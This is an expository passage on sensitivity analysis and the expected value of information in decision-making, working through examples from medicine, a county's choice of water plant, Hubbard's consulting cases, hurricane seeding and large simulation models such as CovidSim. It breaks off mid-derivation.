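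Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, warned that measures based only on the likelihood that a decision will change can greatly overstate its sensitivity, because the change in payoff is often small. Thresholds have the same problem, as Felli and Hazen showed in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999) using a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The doctors who built the model had used thresholds and judged the decision sensitive to five inputs. The best treatment, surgery followed by radiation, gave an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions based on the doctors' ranges and found that learning the true value of any one of the five would add less than 1.2 percent to the 108 weeks, or about nine days.

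The input most worth learning was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five. This is only weak evidence against thresholds, because Felli and Hazen don't list it among the inputs the doctors tested. The five false alarms are better evidence, though they depend on the distributions Felli and Hazen assigned and on how much nine days matter to a patient.

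## The value of information as a measure of which inputs matter

To avoid false alarms like these, a measure has to account for how much a change of choice is worth as well as how likely it is. Howard argued for this in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". Other researchers had been trying to apply Shannon's theory of information to problems outside communications. In that theory, the amount of information in a piece of news depends only on how improbable the news is. If someone is as unlikely to lose all their money on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information. Howard thought a theory based only on probabilities could not describe how important an uncertainty is to a person making a decision, because it leaves out the consequences.

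He proposed instead to price information by the fee worth paying a clairvoyant for it. An input's information value is the highest fee worth paying to learn that input alone, and the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the highest fee worth paying to learn every uncertain input at once.

### The formulas

Let V(d) be the value of option d, which is uncertain because it depends on the uncertain inputs. E stands for an average weighted by probability, and "max" picks the highest figure among the options. Then:

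EVPI = E( max V(d) ) – max E( V(d) )

The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the inputs from the clairvoyant and picks the best option for them, and the results are then averaged over everything the clairvoyant might reveal. In the second term, the decision-maker averages first and then picks the option with the best average, as anyone without a clairvoyant must.

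If the clairvoyant reveals only one input, xᵢ, the decision-maker still has to average over the others:

information value of xᵢ = E( max E( V(d) | xᵢ ) ) – max E( V(d) )

Here E( V(d) | xᵢ ) is the average value of option d for someone who knows xᵢ but none of the other inputs. The information value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information and keep the original choice.

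Call the currently preferred option d*. Averaging its value over all the inputs at once gives the same result as averaging over the other inputs first and then over xᵢ, so we can rewrite the formula:

information value of xᵢ = E( max E( V(d) | xᵢ ) – E( V(d*) | xᵢ ) )

The difference inside the outer brackets is zero for every xᵢ at which d* is still the best option. Where another option is better, the difference is the gain from switching to it. This gives a simpler expression:

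information value of xᵢ = probability that the choice changes × average gain when it changes

Felli and Hazen gave this product as one advantage of information value over the probability of decision change, which is only the product's first factor.

These formulas apply to a decision-maker who chooses by expected value. For one who dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two definitions in use. One is the increase in expected utility, a score that accounts for this dislike, and the other is Howard's fee.

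### What information is worth to the county

If the county learns that plant A's construction cost is high, it switches to B and gains $6 million on average. The chance of a high cost is one half, so the information value is 0.5 × 6 = $3 million. The other three inputs can't change the choice by themselves.

| What the county learns | Share of squared swing in the advantage | Probability of decision change | Average gain when the choice changes | Information value |
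|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's construction cost | 76% | 50% | $6 million | $3 million |
| B's resale value | 19% | 0% | – | $0 |
| A's upkeep | 5% | 0% | – | $0 |
| Demand for water | 0% | 0% | – | $0 |
| All four inputs | 100% | 37.5% | $10 million | $3.75 million |

If the county knew all four inputs, it would switch in three of the eight equally likely cases, gaining $18 million, $2 million or $10 million, so the EVPI is $30 million / 8 = $3.75 million. The extra $750,000 comes from knowing upkeep and resale value, which helps only when construction cost is also known.

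B's resale value accounts for 19 percent of the squared swing in the advantage, but learning it alone has no value. So the importance of inputs in a tornado diagram for the advantage can differ from their information value, even though the diagram already removes shared uncertainties such as demand.

Howard regarded the clairvoyant's fee as an upper limit on what any real research could be worth. He compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. Straub and colleagues suggest that analysts use this limit to decide when to stop refining a model, and stop once removing the remaining uncertainty would be worth little compared with the cost of removing it.

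Real research can be worth much less than the limit. Suppose a survey would predict the county's construction cost correctly 80 percent of the time. If it predicted a high cost, A would still be worth 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 66 = $40.4 million on average, slightly more than B. The county would build A whatever the survey predicted, so the survey would be worthless. If the survey were right 90 percent of the time, a prediction of high cost would lower A's average to $37.2 million, which is $2.8 million less than B, and the survey would be worth 0.5 × 2.8 = $1.4 million. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of such imperfect evidence the *expected value of sample information*.

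### Howard's bidding example

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the unit is $1 million, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000.

If the company knew its cost, its best bid would be $1 million plus half that cost. It would almost always change its bid, but this would raise its expected profit by only about $10,000. If it instead knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that whenever the rival bid exceeded its own expected cost of $500,000. This would double its expected profit, so the information would be worth $281,000.

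The company would be less likely to change its bid after learning the lowest rival bid. A quarter of the time, the rival bid would be below $500,000, and the company's original bid of $1.25 million would lose at no cost. The company's cost therefore ranks first by probability of changing the decision, at nearly 100 percent against 75 percent for the rival bid, but the information value of the rival bid is 27 times as large.

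The rival bid has twice the range of the cost, but this explains little of that difference. Howard's explanation was that the company can control whether it wins the contract if it knows the rival bid. Knowing its own cost protects it from unprofitable work but doesn't help it judge whether it will win.

### Why many inputs are worth nothing

Information that can't change the choice has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. It is therefore normal for an input's value of information to be exactly zero, either because the input affects every option equally or because its whole range lies on one side of the threshold where the best option changes.

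Some of the county's zeros depend on giving each input only two possible values. We can replace each pair of values with a normal distribution that has them as its 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Uncertain input | Information value with two equally likely values | Information value with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A's construction cost | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| B's resale value | $0 | $144,000 |
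| A's upkeep | $0 | $570 |
| Demand for water | $0 | $0 |

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so upkeep could rise far enough to make B the better plant. The chance is about 0.07 percent, and the resulting information value of $570 is negligible for a county choosing a plant. The information value of demand is still exactly zero because demand cancels out when the two plants are compared.

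The information value of construction cost falls by half, although the 10–90 range hasn't changed. It falls because the probability of switching drops from 50 to 21 percent, while the average gain from switching rises only to about $7.1 million. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain more generally that the value of information depends on the distribution the analyst uses to represent current knowledge. A tornado diagram avoids this difficulty because it needs only a range, but it can't show how likely an input is to cross its threshold.

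Strong and Oakley (2013) give a larger example in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*. Their hypothetical model compares two drug treatments using 19 uncertain inputs and values a year of life in full health at £10,000. Treatment 2 is worth £5,585 per patient on average and treatment 1 is worth £5,057, but treatment 2 is worth more in only 54 percent of simulated cases. The EVPI is £1,046 per patient.

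| Uncertain input | Information value per patient |
|---|---|
| Quality-of-life gain for patients who respond to treatment 1 | £612 |
| Duration of response to treatment 2 | £459 |
| Quality-of-life gain for patients who respond to treatment 2 | £272 |
| Share of patients who respond to treatment 2 | £231 |
| Share of patients who respond to treatment 1 | £23 |
| Duration of response to treatment 1 | £12 |
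| Each of the 13 other inputs | Less than £0.01 |

The 13 inputs at the bottom include the cost of a day in hospital, even though it is very uncertain, with a mean of £400 and a standard deviation of £200. Multiplying each treatment's average admission rate by its average length of stay gives 0.52 hospital days per patient for treatment 1 and 0.488 for treatment 2, so the cost of a day affects both treatments almost equally. Even if hospital care were free, treatment 2's average advantage of £528 would shrink by only about £13.

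Four inputs have large information values here, but Strong and Oakley's model is only an illustration, so it isn't evidence that information value is this concentrated in real decisions. It would also make no sense to report that the top four inputs account for some percentage of the information value, because the inputs' separate values need not add up to the EVPI. The six largest here add up to about £1,608, well above the EVPI of £1,046, whereas the county's separate values add up to less than its EVPI.

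### The throat-cancer decision

Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, trace the use of information value in sensitivity analysis to Felli and Hazen. The idea is somewhat older, as Chávez and Henrion described it in 1994 as the most powerful method of sensitivity analysis. But Felli and Hazen tested it against conclusions that other analysts had published, most fully in their reanalysis of the throat-cancer decision.

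The original model, from 1987, compared surgery, radiation and combinations of the two for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. The doctors who built the model drew graphs in which they varied one or two inputs at a time. They concluded that the choice was quite sensitive to one input: how much adding radiation would improve on surgery's chance of disease-free survival. They judged it somewhat sensitive to four others:

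- the chance of dying from surgery
- the chance of disease-free survival after surgery
- quality of life after surgery
- quality of life after radiation

Felli and Hazen assigned probability distributions to ten of the model's inputs and held three at their base values. With one exception, they put the peak of each distribution at the doctors' base value and 95 percent of the probability inside the doctors' plausible range. They assumed the inputs were independent and estimated the information values by simulation.

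Learning all the inputs would add 6.066 weeks on average, or 5.62 percent of the 108 weeks expected from the best treatment. Felli and Hazen considered this gain significant. None of the doctors' five inputs reached 1.2 percent. Even the most valuable single input, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was worth less than 2.7 percent, or about 20 days. Felli and Hazen called sensitivity at this level "marginal at best", though they left the final judgment to the decision-maker.

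Like the capacity of system 1 in the engineering example, the radiation input describes a competing option. The model calculates the chance of disease-free survival after combined treatment by multiplying the chance after surgery by the improvement from adding radiation, so the chance after radiation alone doesn't enter the calculation. The radiation input probably matters because patients could do without the surgery if radiation alone worked much better than expected.

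Because of the distributions used, the finding that the doctors' five inputs had little value is more convincing than the finding about which input was worth most. The doctors' base value for disease-free survival after radiation was 5.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent. Felli and Hazen's method left a 2.5 percent probability that the true figure was between 15 and 100 percent. Some of this input's information value may come from that small chance of a far better result than the doctors thought plausible, and with a shorter-tailed distribution it might not have ranked first. But long tails tend to raise information values, and the chance of dying from surgery, which also had a long tail, was still worth less than 1.2 percent.

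Thresholds can be expected to produce false alarms because two options are worth the same at the threshold, so an input slightly past it makes the other option only slightly better. Even when a plausible value would change the choice, the change may gain almost nothing. In their 1998 article, *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen extended this criticism to measures based on Shannon entropy. They argued that these measures also reflect only how likely the decision is to change, and they compared the measures on three problems from the medical literature.

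Felli and Hazen also carried out a wider empirical study of how well sensitivity analyses capture a problem's real sensitivity. In the throat-cancer article, they report the study's finding that conventional analyses typically overstate sensitivity, but not how many decisions they examined or how often the error occurred. The throat-cancer case shows how the error can occur, but a single case can't show how common it is.

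### Estimating information values by simulation

The county's information values can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but most models require simulation. The EVPI is the easier quantity to estimate. The analyst draws a random value for every input, runs the model for each option with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimate is the average of the best result from each draw, minus the highest average result of any single option.

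The information value of a single input is harder because the analyst has to find an average for each option before picking the best one. The traditional method is *nested simulation*:

1. Draw a value for the input of interest.
2. Keep that value fixed, draw many sets of values for the other inputs, and average each option's results.
3. Record the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, average the recorded figures, and subtract the average result of the option that is best overall.

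With 1,000 draws at each level, this takes a million runs for one input. It also tends to overestimate the information value, because the averages in step 2 contain random error and picking the highest one favors options that came out too high by chance. An input whose information value is zero can therefore appear to have a small positive one.

Strong and Oakley found a way to reuse a single set of runs for every input. The analyst varies all the inputs together in, say, a million runs, sorts the runs by the value of one input, and divides them into 1,000 groups of 1,000. Within each group, that input is nearly constant while the others vary freely, so the group can replace step 2. To study another input, the analyst sorts the same runs again by that input.

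In Strong and Oakley's drug example, the duration of response to treatment 1 has a true information value of £11.56. Nested simulation gave £77.65, and their sorting method gave £14.86. They estimated that nested simulation would need about 100 million runs to match the sorting method's accuracy on one input. The sorting method was also about four times as fast for the same number of runs, and about 800 times as fast in a version of the model with more complicated dependence between inputs.

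Regression replaces the groups with a smooth curve. For each option, the analyst plots the results of all the runs against the input of interest and fits a flexible curve. The curve's height estimates the option's average value at each value of the input, so the analyst can pick the highest curve at each point and average as before. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) recommends generalized additive models for single inputs because they take negligible computing time. These models become unstable for groups of six or more inputs. For large groups, the review recommends Gaussian process regression, even though its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

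The University of Sheffield's *SAVI* (2025), a free online tool, calculates the EVPI and the information values of single inputs or groups in seconds, using simulation results the analyst already has. In the 1960s, Howard put this calculation last partly because it took so much computing. Computing time is no longer a good reason to stop at a tornado diagram, though the analyst still has to provide probability distributions for the inputs.

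### What health-economics guidance asks for

Health agencies use these methods when deciding whether to pay for a treatment and what further evidence to request. Dutch guidelines require the EVPI whenever the probability that a treatment is cost-effective is below 100 percent, according to *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*. That should include nearly all treatments. But the EVPI covers all the inputs together, so it can show that uncertainty matters without showing which input is responsible.

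Portugal's new guide focuses more on individual sources of uncertainty. According to *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*, a submission must list further evidence that could be valuable, starting from the key sources of uncertainty, and quantitative analyses should help identify them. The agency can then request that evidence before it next reviews the treatment. For advanced cell therapies, the systematic review *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* describes the value of information about individual inputs as crucial for choosing what data to collect.

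The review's information values are for the whole population of patients. Analysts calculate them by multiplying the value per patient by the number of patients the decision affects. The Dutch heart-failure study expected about 285,000 eligible patients over five years, so an information value of €10 per patient would come to about €2.9 million before discounting. Multiplying by the number of patients doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, but it can show that information about an input that seems negligible per patient is worth an expensive trial.

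### Large effects with no information value

An input with no information value for one decision can still have a large effect on the outcome. Demand moves the value of plant A from $20 million to $80 million, and the county would want to know demand before setting water charges or borrowing money. Demand could have a high information value in either of those separate decisions. An information value applies only to the decision and the set of options for which it was calculated.

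The choice can also depend heavily on an input that has no information value because it is already known. Suppose $25 million of plant A's base value is a grant that the government has already guaranteed and that plant B wouldn't receive. The county is certain of the grant, so its information value is zero. Without the grant, A would be worth $25 million, which is $15 million less than B. A list of inputs ranked by information value would leave out the grant, even though the county would need to mention it to explain to a resident why it chose A.

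## What practitioners and large models report about how many inputs matter

McNamee and Celona's rule that three or four inputs carry most of the uncertainty comes from consulting experience, and Felli and Hazen's throat-cancer case is a single decision. To support a general claim, someone would have to examine many decisions and count the inputs in each before knowing which ones mattered. The available evidence falls short of this. One consultant has examined many decisions, but readers have to take his word for the results, and the researchers who published their counts in full looked at only one model each.

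### Hubbard's count

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who helps companies measure what they consider intangible, gives the broadest count in his book *How to Measure Anything*. By 1999, he had analyzed the business cases for about 20 major investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain inputs such as development cost, adoption rate and revenue growth. He used an Excel macro to calculate the information value of every input and found that "the vast majority" had a value of zero.

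Hubbard also compared these values with what his clients had been measuring. The inputs with high information values were routinely ones the client had never measured, and the inputs that took most of the client's measuring time usually had little or no information value. He calls this the *measurement inversion*. He later applied the same test to another 40 projects, in fields including military logistics, environmental policy and venture capital, and noticed the same pattern.

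Hubbard claims that few inputs have any information value and that clients measure the wrong ones. Either claim could be true without the other, since a client could be measuring the right three inputs out of 60 or neglecting 30 valuable ones.

The later sources mostly repeat the claim about clients. *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), an article by Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson in Analytics, raises the number of analyses to more than 80 and reports that what clients measured was "virtually always" very different from what they needed to measure. It doesn't update the finding about zeros. *How to Measure Anything in Project Management*, a more recent set of slides by Hubbard, Budzier and Leed, claims that the inversion occurs in nearly every industry, profession and type of decision, but gives no count. The consultancy Crisp says in a speaker biography that Hubbard has completed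 over 200 projects, but this is not a count of tests of the inversion.

Hubbard told Hubler in *How to measure everything* that a business case could have dozens of inputs, but only a few needed measuring because the rest had little bearing on the decision. This is weaker than the claim that the rest have zero information value, and easier to believe, because an input with a normal distribution almost always has some information value, even if it is as small as the $570 for the county's upkeep cost.

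This is extensive expert testimony, but nobody else can check it, because neither the book's account nor the 2014 article includes the models, the ranges or a table of information values. "The vast majority" of 60 inputs could mean 40 or 57, which would leave 20 inputs or three. Hubbard's cases also came from his own clients, who he has acknowledged select themselves, rather than from a defined population of decisions. Companies may hire a measurement consultant mainly when they have been measuring badly.

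He also has a commercial interest in the result. His firm, Hubbard Decision Research, sells these analyses and training in estimating probabilities, and the 2014 article concludes that the best protection against the inversion is to calculate information values. The claim may still be true, but an independent analyst would need to find the same pattern in other people's models before we could give it much more weight than McNamee and Celona's rule.

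### A lease that we can check

One of Hubbard's teaching examples is small enough for us to calculate the information values ourselves. A manufacturer is considering a one-year lease on a machine for $400,000, with no right to cancel. The machine would save money on maintenance, labor and raw materials for every unit the factory makes:

annual savings = (maintenance + labor + raw materials savings per unit) × units produced

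The manufacturer's experts give each input a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value, which is slightly wider than a 10–90 range. Hubbard's illustration uses normal distributions, so the base case is (15 + 3 + 6) × 25,000 = $600,000 in savings, or $200,000 more than the lease costs. The chance of a loss is about 14 percent.

| Uncertain input | 90 percent range | Threshold with the others at base | Information value |
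|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 15,000 to 35,000 | 16,667 | $5,700 |
| Maintenance savings per unit | $10 to $20 | $7 | $100 |
| Labor savings per unit | –$2 to $8 | –$5 | $100 |
| Raw materials savings per unit | $3 to $9 | –$2 | Less than $1 |
| All four inputs | | | $10,600 |

Only the number of units has a threshold inside its range. Its information value is more than 50 times that of any other input, so the example fits Hubbard's pattern well. Rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, the information values of the other three inputs would be zero.

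The last row is less encouraging, because learning all four inputs is worth $10,600, nearly twice as much as learning the number of units alone. The separate values of learning each kind of savings add up to about $200, but learning all three together is worth about $2,100. Low maintenance savings alone wouldn't make the lease unprofitable, but low savings of all three kinds could. Hubbard's macro calculated a value for each input separately, so the inputs it valued at zero could still be worth learning as a group.

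The zeros also depend heavily on the ranges. If the range for maintenance savings were twice as wide, from $5 to $25, the information value of that variable would rise from $100 to about $6,700, which is more than the information value of the number of units. An error of this size is realistic, because in some of the studies that *How to Measure Anything* draws on, people's 90 percent ranges contained the true value only half the time. Hubbard trains his clients' experts to correct this before he uses their estimates, and the 2014 article reports that about 80 percent of people can learn to be almost perfectly calibrated. This is a good reason to trust his zeros more than those of an analyst who skips the training.

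### Why clients seem to measure the wrong things

The inversion could also result from successful measurement. Information value depends on the uncertainty that remains, so an input that a company has tracked for years may have a low information value because the tracking has already reduced the uncertainty about it.

Suppose the manufacturer in the lease example had kept careful production records and could predict its output to within 1,000 units. The information value of the number of units would fall from $5,700 to practically nothing. Maintenance and labor savings, which the company had never measured, would then have the highest information values, at $100 each. The company would have been right to measure output, but a consultant who arrived at this point would find that it had put all its effort into an input with practically no information value and neglected the most valuable ones.

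Hubbard accepts part of this. He has suggested that companies know more about familiar inputs because they have measured them before, and keep measuring them because they know how. He thinks their mistake is to continue after the uncertainty has gone. That criticism is reasonable, but his explanation changes what his count of inputs with zero information value means. Some of those inputs never affected the choice, while others affect it a great deal but are already well known. Only the first group supports the claim that few inputs drive decisions. To separate the two groups, an analyst would have to recalculate the information values using the ranges people would have given before the company took any measurements.

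Chance could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose three of a project's 60 inputs are valuable and the client has measured ten inputs picked at random. The probability that it missed all three is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 57 percent

So if information value is concentrated in a few inputs, more than half of all clients would miss every valuable input even if they had no bias against those inputs. Hubbard makes the stronger claim that the value of measuring an input is usually *inversely* related to the attention it gets. To establish that, he would have to show that clients do worse than random selection at picking valuable inputs.

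Some of his examples do look like real neglect. He told Hubler that analyses of computer systems at the US Environmental Protection Agency had nearly left out the systems' effect on public health because it seemed intangible, even though this benefit was much larger and more uncertain than the productivity gains people usually measure. Successful measurement can't explain that case, since nobody had measured the health effect.

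Hubbard's best-known example is less clear. A British insurance company employed three or four people full time to count "function points", a measure of software complexity, and used the counts to predict how much work each project would take. Hubbard checked the company's records for more than 300 projects and found that the function-point estimates were on average no closer to the actual effort than the project managers' initial guesses.

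The company was clearly wasting its money on function-point counts, which didn't improve its estimates of the effort a project requires. But that effort may have mattered a great deal when the company chose which software to build. The example shows that a measuring method can be useless, as a survey of the county's construction cost would be if it were right only 80 percent of the time. It doesn't show that the input had no information value.

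### The decision to seed hurricanes

Hubbard's analyses are private, but in 1972 Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published a full decision analysis in *Science*, "The Decision to Seed Hurricanes". The US government had been dropping silver iodide into hurricanes to try to weaken them. When it seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in August 1969, the storm's maximum winds fell by 31 percent on one day and 15 percent on the other. The analysts asked whether the government should seed a hurricane heading for the coast.

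Nobody knew how much a storm's winds would change before landfall, even without seeding. The table lists five possible changes, the property damage each would cause, and the probability the analysts gave each.

| Change in wind speed | Property damage | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | $336 million | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| +16% | $191 million | 14.3% | 20.6% |
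| None | $100 million | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| –16% | $47 million | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| –34% | $16 million | 17.2% | 5.4% |

Seeding lowers the expected damage from $116 million to about $94 million, including $250,000 for the operation, so on these figures the government should seed.

Because the table is public, we can check which uncertainties this conclusion depends on. Damage rises steeply with wind speed, by a factor of about 20 from the bottom row to the top, so an error in the damage estimates would change both expected values a great deal. But like an error in demand for water in the county's decision, it could hardly change the choice. A seeded hurricane is less likely than an unseeded one to reach any given wind speed in the table. For example, the chance that winds strengthen by at least 16 percent is about 18 percent with seeding and 26 percent without. As long as stronger winds cause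 more damage, seeding therefore reduces expected damage whatever the dollar amounts in the second column. Only the small cost of the operation could outweigh that reduction.

#### Responsibility for the storm

The choice is much closer once the government's responsibility is included. A hurricane that strengthens by itself is an act of nature, but if it strengthens after the government seeds it, people will blame the government and may sue. To account for this, the analysts added a cost to seeding equal to 50 percent of the property damage if winds rose by 32 percent, 30 percent if they rose by 16 percent, and 5 percent if they didn't change.

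These charges add about $16.5 million to the expected cost of seeding and reduce its advantage from about $22 million to about $5 million. If the charges were a third higher, the government should not seed the storm. This input is a judgment about how much worse it is for a government to cause harm than to allow it, which more research flights could not settle.

The other input that governs the choice is whether seeding works. The analysts gave a 49 percent probability that it usually weakens hurricanes, 49 percent that it has no effect, and 2 percent that it usually strengthens them. If the government learned that seeding had no effect, it would save about $23.5 million by not seeding, nearly all of it in responsibility charges. That possibility alone makes the information worth 0.49 × $23.5 million = $11.5 million for a single storm, and the small chance that seeding is harmful adds a little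 more. The information has a 51 percent chance of changing the decision.

So two inputs drive the choice: the effect of seeding and the cost of being responsible. Later events support the emphasis on the first. Researchers found that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and that unseeded storms often go through the same changes that had looked like effects of seeding. Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011), in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?*, report that the government ended the program in 1983 because the technique wasn't viable and the results weren't statistically significant.

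The study is weaker evidence for the general claim than it may appear. The published model has only about four uncertain parts: the natural change in the winds, the effect of seeding, the damage at each wind speed, and the responsibility cost. The two that matter are therefore about half of the total. The analysts had simplified the problem before publishing it, so readers can check which of the remaining inputs matter but can't count how many others were left out or test whether those mattered.

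#### A later study of the same kind of decision

Klima and colleagues analyzed another way of weakening hurricanes, in which floating pumps bring cold water to the surface ahead of the storm. They compared the pumps with adding shutters and stronger roofs to buildings. Their hypothetical hurricane was 48 hours from Miami. They gave three values to each of three uncertain inputs (wind speed, speed of travel and direction), which produced 27 possible storms.

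Natural variation among these storms affected damage more than either the pumps or the shutters did. As in the seeding study, the government would face the biggest source of uncertainty about damage whichever option it chose.

The benefit of the pumps depends strongly on how long the storm spends over the cooled water. If the water is 1°C cooler, a Category 3 hurricane would lose about 7 percent of its wind speed in an hour and a half and about 15 percent in two hours, and it might collapse in seven. The time over cooled water affects the pumps but not the shutters, so it matters more to the choice than general uncertainty about the weather.

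But Klima and colleagues openly assumed for most of the analysis that the pumps could be made to work as advertised, because they wanted to know whether the idea would be worth pursuing even in that case. The most important input in the seeding study was whether the technique works at all. Klima and colleagues fixed the counterpart of that input from the start, so a ranking of the remaining inputs couldn't have put it at the top. An analyst's short list can therefore leave out a decisive input because someone turned it into an assumption.

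### Models with hundreds of inputs

Scientists who build large simulation models have reported more openly how many inputs matter. In a 1997 article, "Searching for Important Factors in Simulation Models with Many Factors", Bert Bettonvil and Jack Kleijnen studied a Dutch greenhouse-effect model with 281 inputs. They found the 15 most important inputs in 154 runs of the model, while a tornado diagram would have taken 563.

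They saved runs by testing inputs in groups, a method called *sequential bifurcation*. The analyst runs the model twice, once with every input at the value that gives a low output and once with every input at the value that gives a high output. The difference between the two outputs is the combined effect of all the inputs. The analyst then splits the inputs into two groups, finds the effect of each, drops any group whose effect is negligible, and splits the others again.

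Suppose a model has eight inputs and only the sixth has any effect, which is to raise the output by 10:

1. With all eight inputs low, the output is 0.
2. With all eight high, it is 10, so something matters.
3. With only inputs 1 to 4 high, it is 0, so the analyst drops all four.
4. With inputs 1 to 6 high, it is 10, so the effect comes from input 5 or 6, and the analyst drops 7 and 8.
5. With inputs 1 to 5 high, it is 0, so the effect comes from input 6.

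This takes five runs, compared with nine if the analyst starts from a base run and varies one input at a time. The saving is larger when there are more inputs and most of them have very little effect.

The method works only if the analyst knows in advance whether each input raises or lowers the output. Otherwise, one input in a group could raise the output by 10 while another lowers it by 10, and the analyst would drop both because their effects cancel. When the directions are known, dropping a group is better justified than dropping the inputs with short bars on a tornado diagram, because the analyst has tested the group's combined effect. If 20 small effects added up to a large one, the analyst would keep the group.

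The result is good evidence that a model with hundreds of inputs can have only a few important ones, but weaker evidence that most models do. Researchers develop a method like this for models in which they expect few inputs to matter, and it would save little effort if most inputs mattered. The figure of 15 also depends on where the analysts stopped splitting. They would have kept more inputs with a lower cutoff for what counts as negligible.

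#### The CovidSim study

Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined an even larger model in "The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code" (2021). CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates the spread of COVID-19, and the British government relied on it in part when deciding how to contain the virus in spring 2020. Edeling and colleagues found that its predictions were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters.

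The ratio of 19 to 940 exaggerates how much the testing narrowed the list. The team first cut the 940 parameters to 60, relying largely on expert judgment, and then tested those 60 by varying them together. Their adaptive sampling method spent more runs on parameters that turned out to have large effects. Testing cut the list from 60 to 19, or to about a third of its length. The experts may well have been right to exclude the other 880 parameters, but any they wrongly dismissed would not have appeared in the results.

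Three of these 19 parameters accounted for as much as two thirds of the variance in the predictions: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how long people wait before isolating, and how well social distancing works.

Having a short list of influential inputs did not make the predictions reliable. Edeling and colleagues found that the model magnified uncertainty in the inputs by up to 300 percent. The model also fit the observed data poorly, and uncertainty in its parameters did not fully explain the mismatch. Knowing which inputs matter most helps researchers decide what to study next, but the output can remain very uncertain when those inputs are hard to estimate precisely.

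#### Effects on output and effects on a choice

Both studies rank inputs by their effect on the model's predictions, not by their effect on which policy is best. The time an infected person takes to become infectious is near the top of Edeling and colleagues' list, but it could have no effect on a government's choice between two policies, just as demand had no effect on the county's choice. The effectiveness of social distancing is more likely to affect the choice because it changes the results only of policies that include distancing.

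A list of inputs that affect the choice would probably be shorter in many cases. But if two policies led to nearly the same number of deaths, it could also include some inputs that the output ranking missed.

### How far each count generalizes

The four main sources use different measures of importance, so their counts can't be averaged into a typical number of inputs that matter.

| Source | Measure of importance | Inputs at the start | Inputs that mattered | Public model? |
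|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbard's IT cases | Information value of each input | 40 to 80 in each of about 20 cases | A small minority, with no figure | No |
| Hurricane seeding | Effect on the choice | About 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Greenhouse model | Effect on the output | 281 | 15 | Yes |
| CovidSim | Effect on the output | 940, of which the team tested 60 | 19 | Yes |

Hubbard's evidence is the most relevant, because he calculated information values for dozens of real decisions, but it is also the hardest to verify. An analyst could reasonably expect from his findings that most inputs in a large business case will have little information value by themselves. The findings don't give a reliable estimate of how many inputs that will be, and they are a weaker guide to decisions unlike those that companies pay consultants to analyze.

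Anyone can rework the choice in the seeding study, but the analysts had already reduced the problem to a handful of inputs. The greenhouse and CovidSim studies start with hundreds of inputs and report how many they kept. They make it plausible that a large model's output often depends mainly on a few inputs, though two models are too few to establish how often this happens.

None of these four sources combines all these strengths. The most useful evidence would come from a collection of public decision models, selected by a stated rule, for which an analyst calculated how many of each model's inputs could change the preferred option, both separately and in groups.

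## Why a few inputs usually dominate, and models in which none does

Even without that evidence, we have reason to expect a few inputs to dominate. Inputs differ in how much they move the result, and squaring those swings exaggerates the differences. An input doesn't affect the decision if it is too weak to move the result past the point where a different option becomes better. Modelers also choose how finely to divide a problem into inputs, and they often use a few large ones.

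### Squaring unequal swings

Suppose every bar on a tornado diagram is half as long as the bar above it. However many bars follow, the top three make up about 88 percent of the total length and 98 percent of the total squared swing:

(1 + 1/4 + 1/16) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1.3125 / 1.3333 = 98%

The concentration weakens as the bars become more alike.

| Length of each bar relative to the one above | Top three's share of length | Top three's share of squared swing |
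|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 49% | 74% |
| 90% | 27% | 47% |
| 100% (20 equal bars) | 15% | 15% |

McNamee and Celona's rule that three or four inputs capture 80 to 90 percent of the uncertainty holds if each bar is between about a fifth and a third shorter than the one above. These differences are moderate and arise easily. An input that is three times as uncertain as another and has three times the effect per unit has nine times the swing and 81 times the squared swing.

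A few inputs usually dominate partly because shares of variance can't add up to more than 100 percent. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) points out that a model therefore can't have many inputs with large shares. If an analyst counts an input as influential when its share exceeds 5 percent, and the inputs' effects are additive, at most 19 inputs can qualify, even in a model with thousands. A short list produced by such a cutoff is not evidence that the remaining inputs are negligible together.

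### Inputs too weak to change the choice

There is a limit to how many inputs can change a choice by themselves. Suppose there are two options, the effects add, and input i is equally likely to raise or lower the advantage by hᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the advantage is

σ² = h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²

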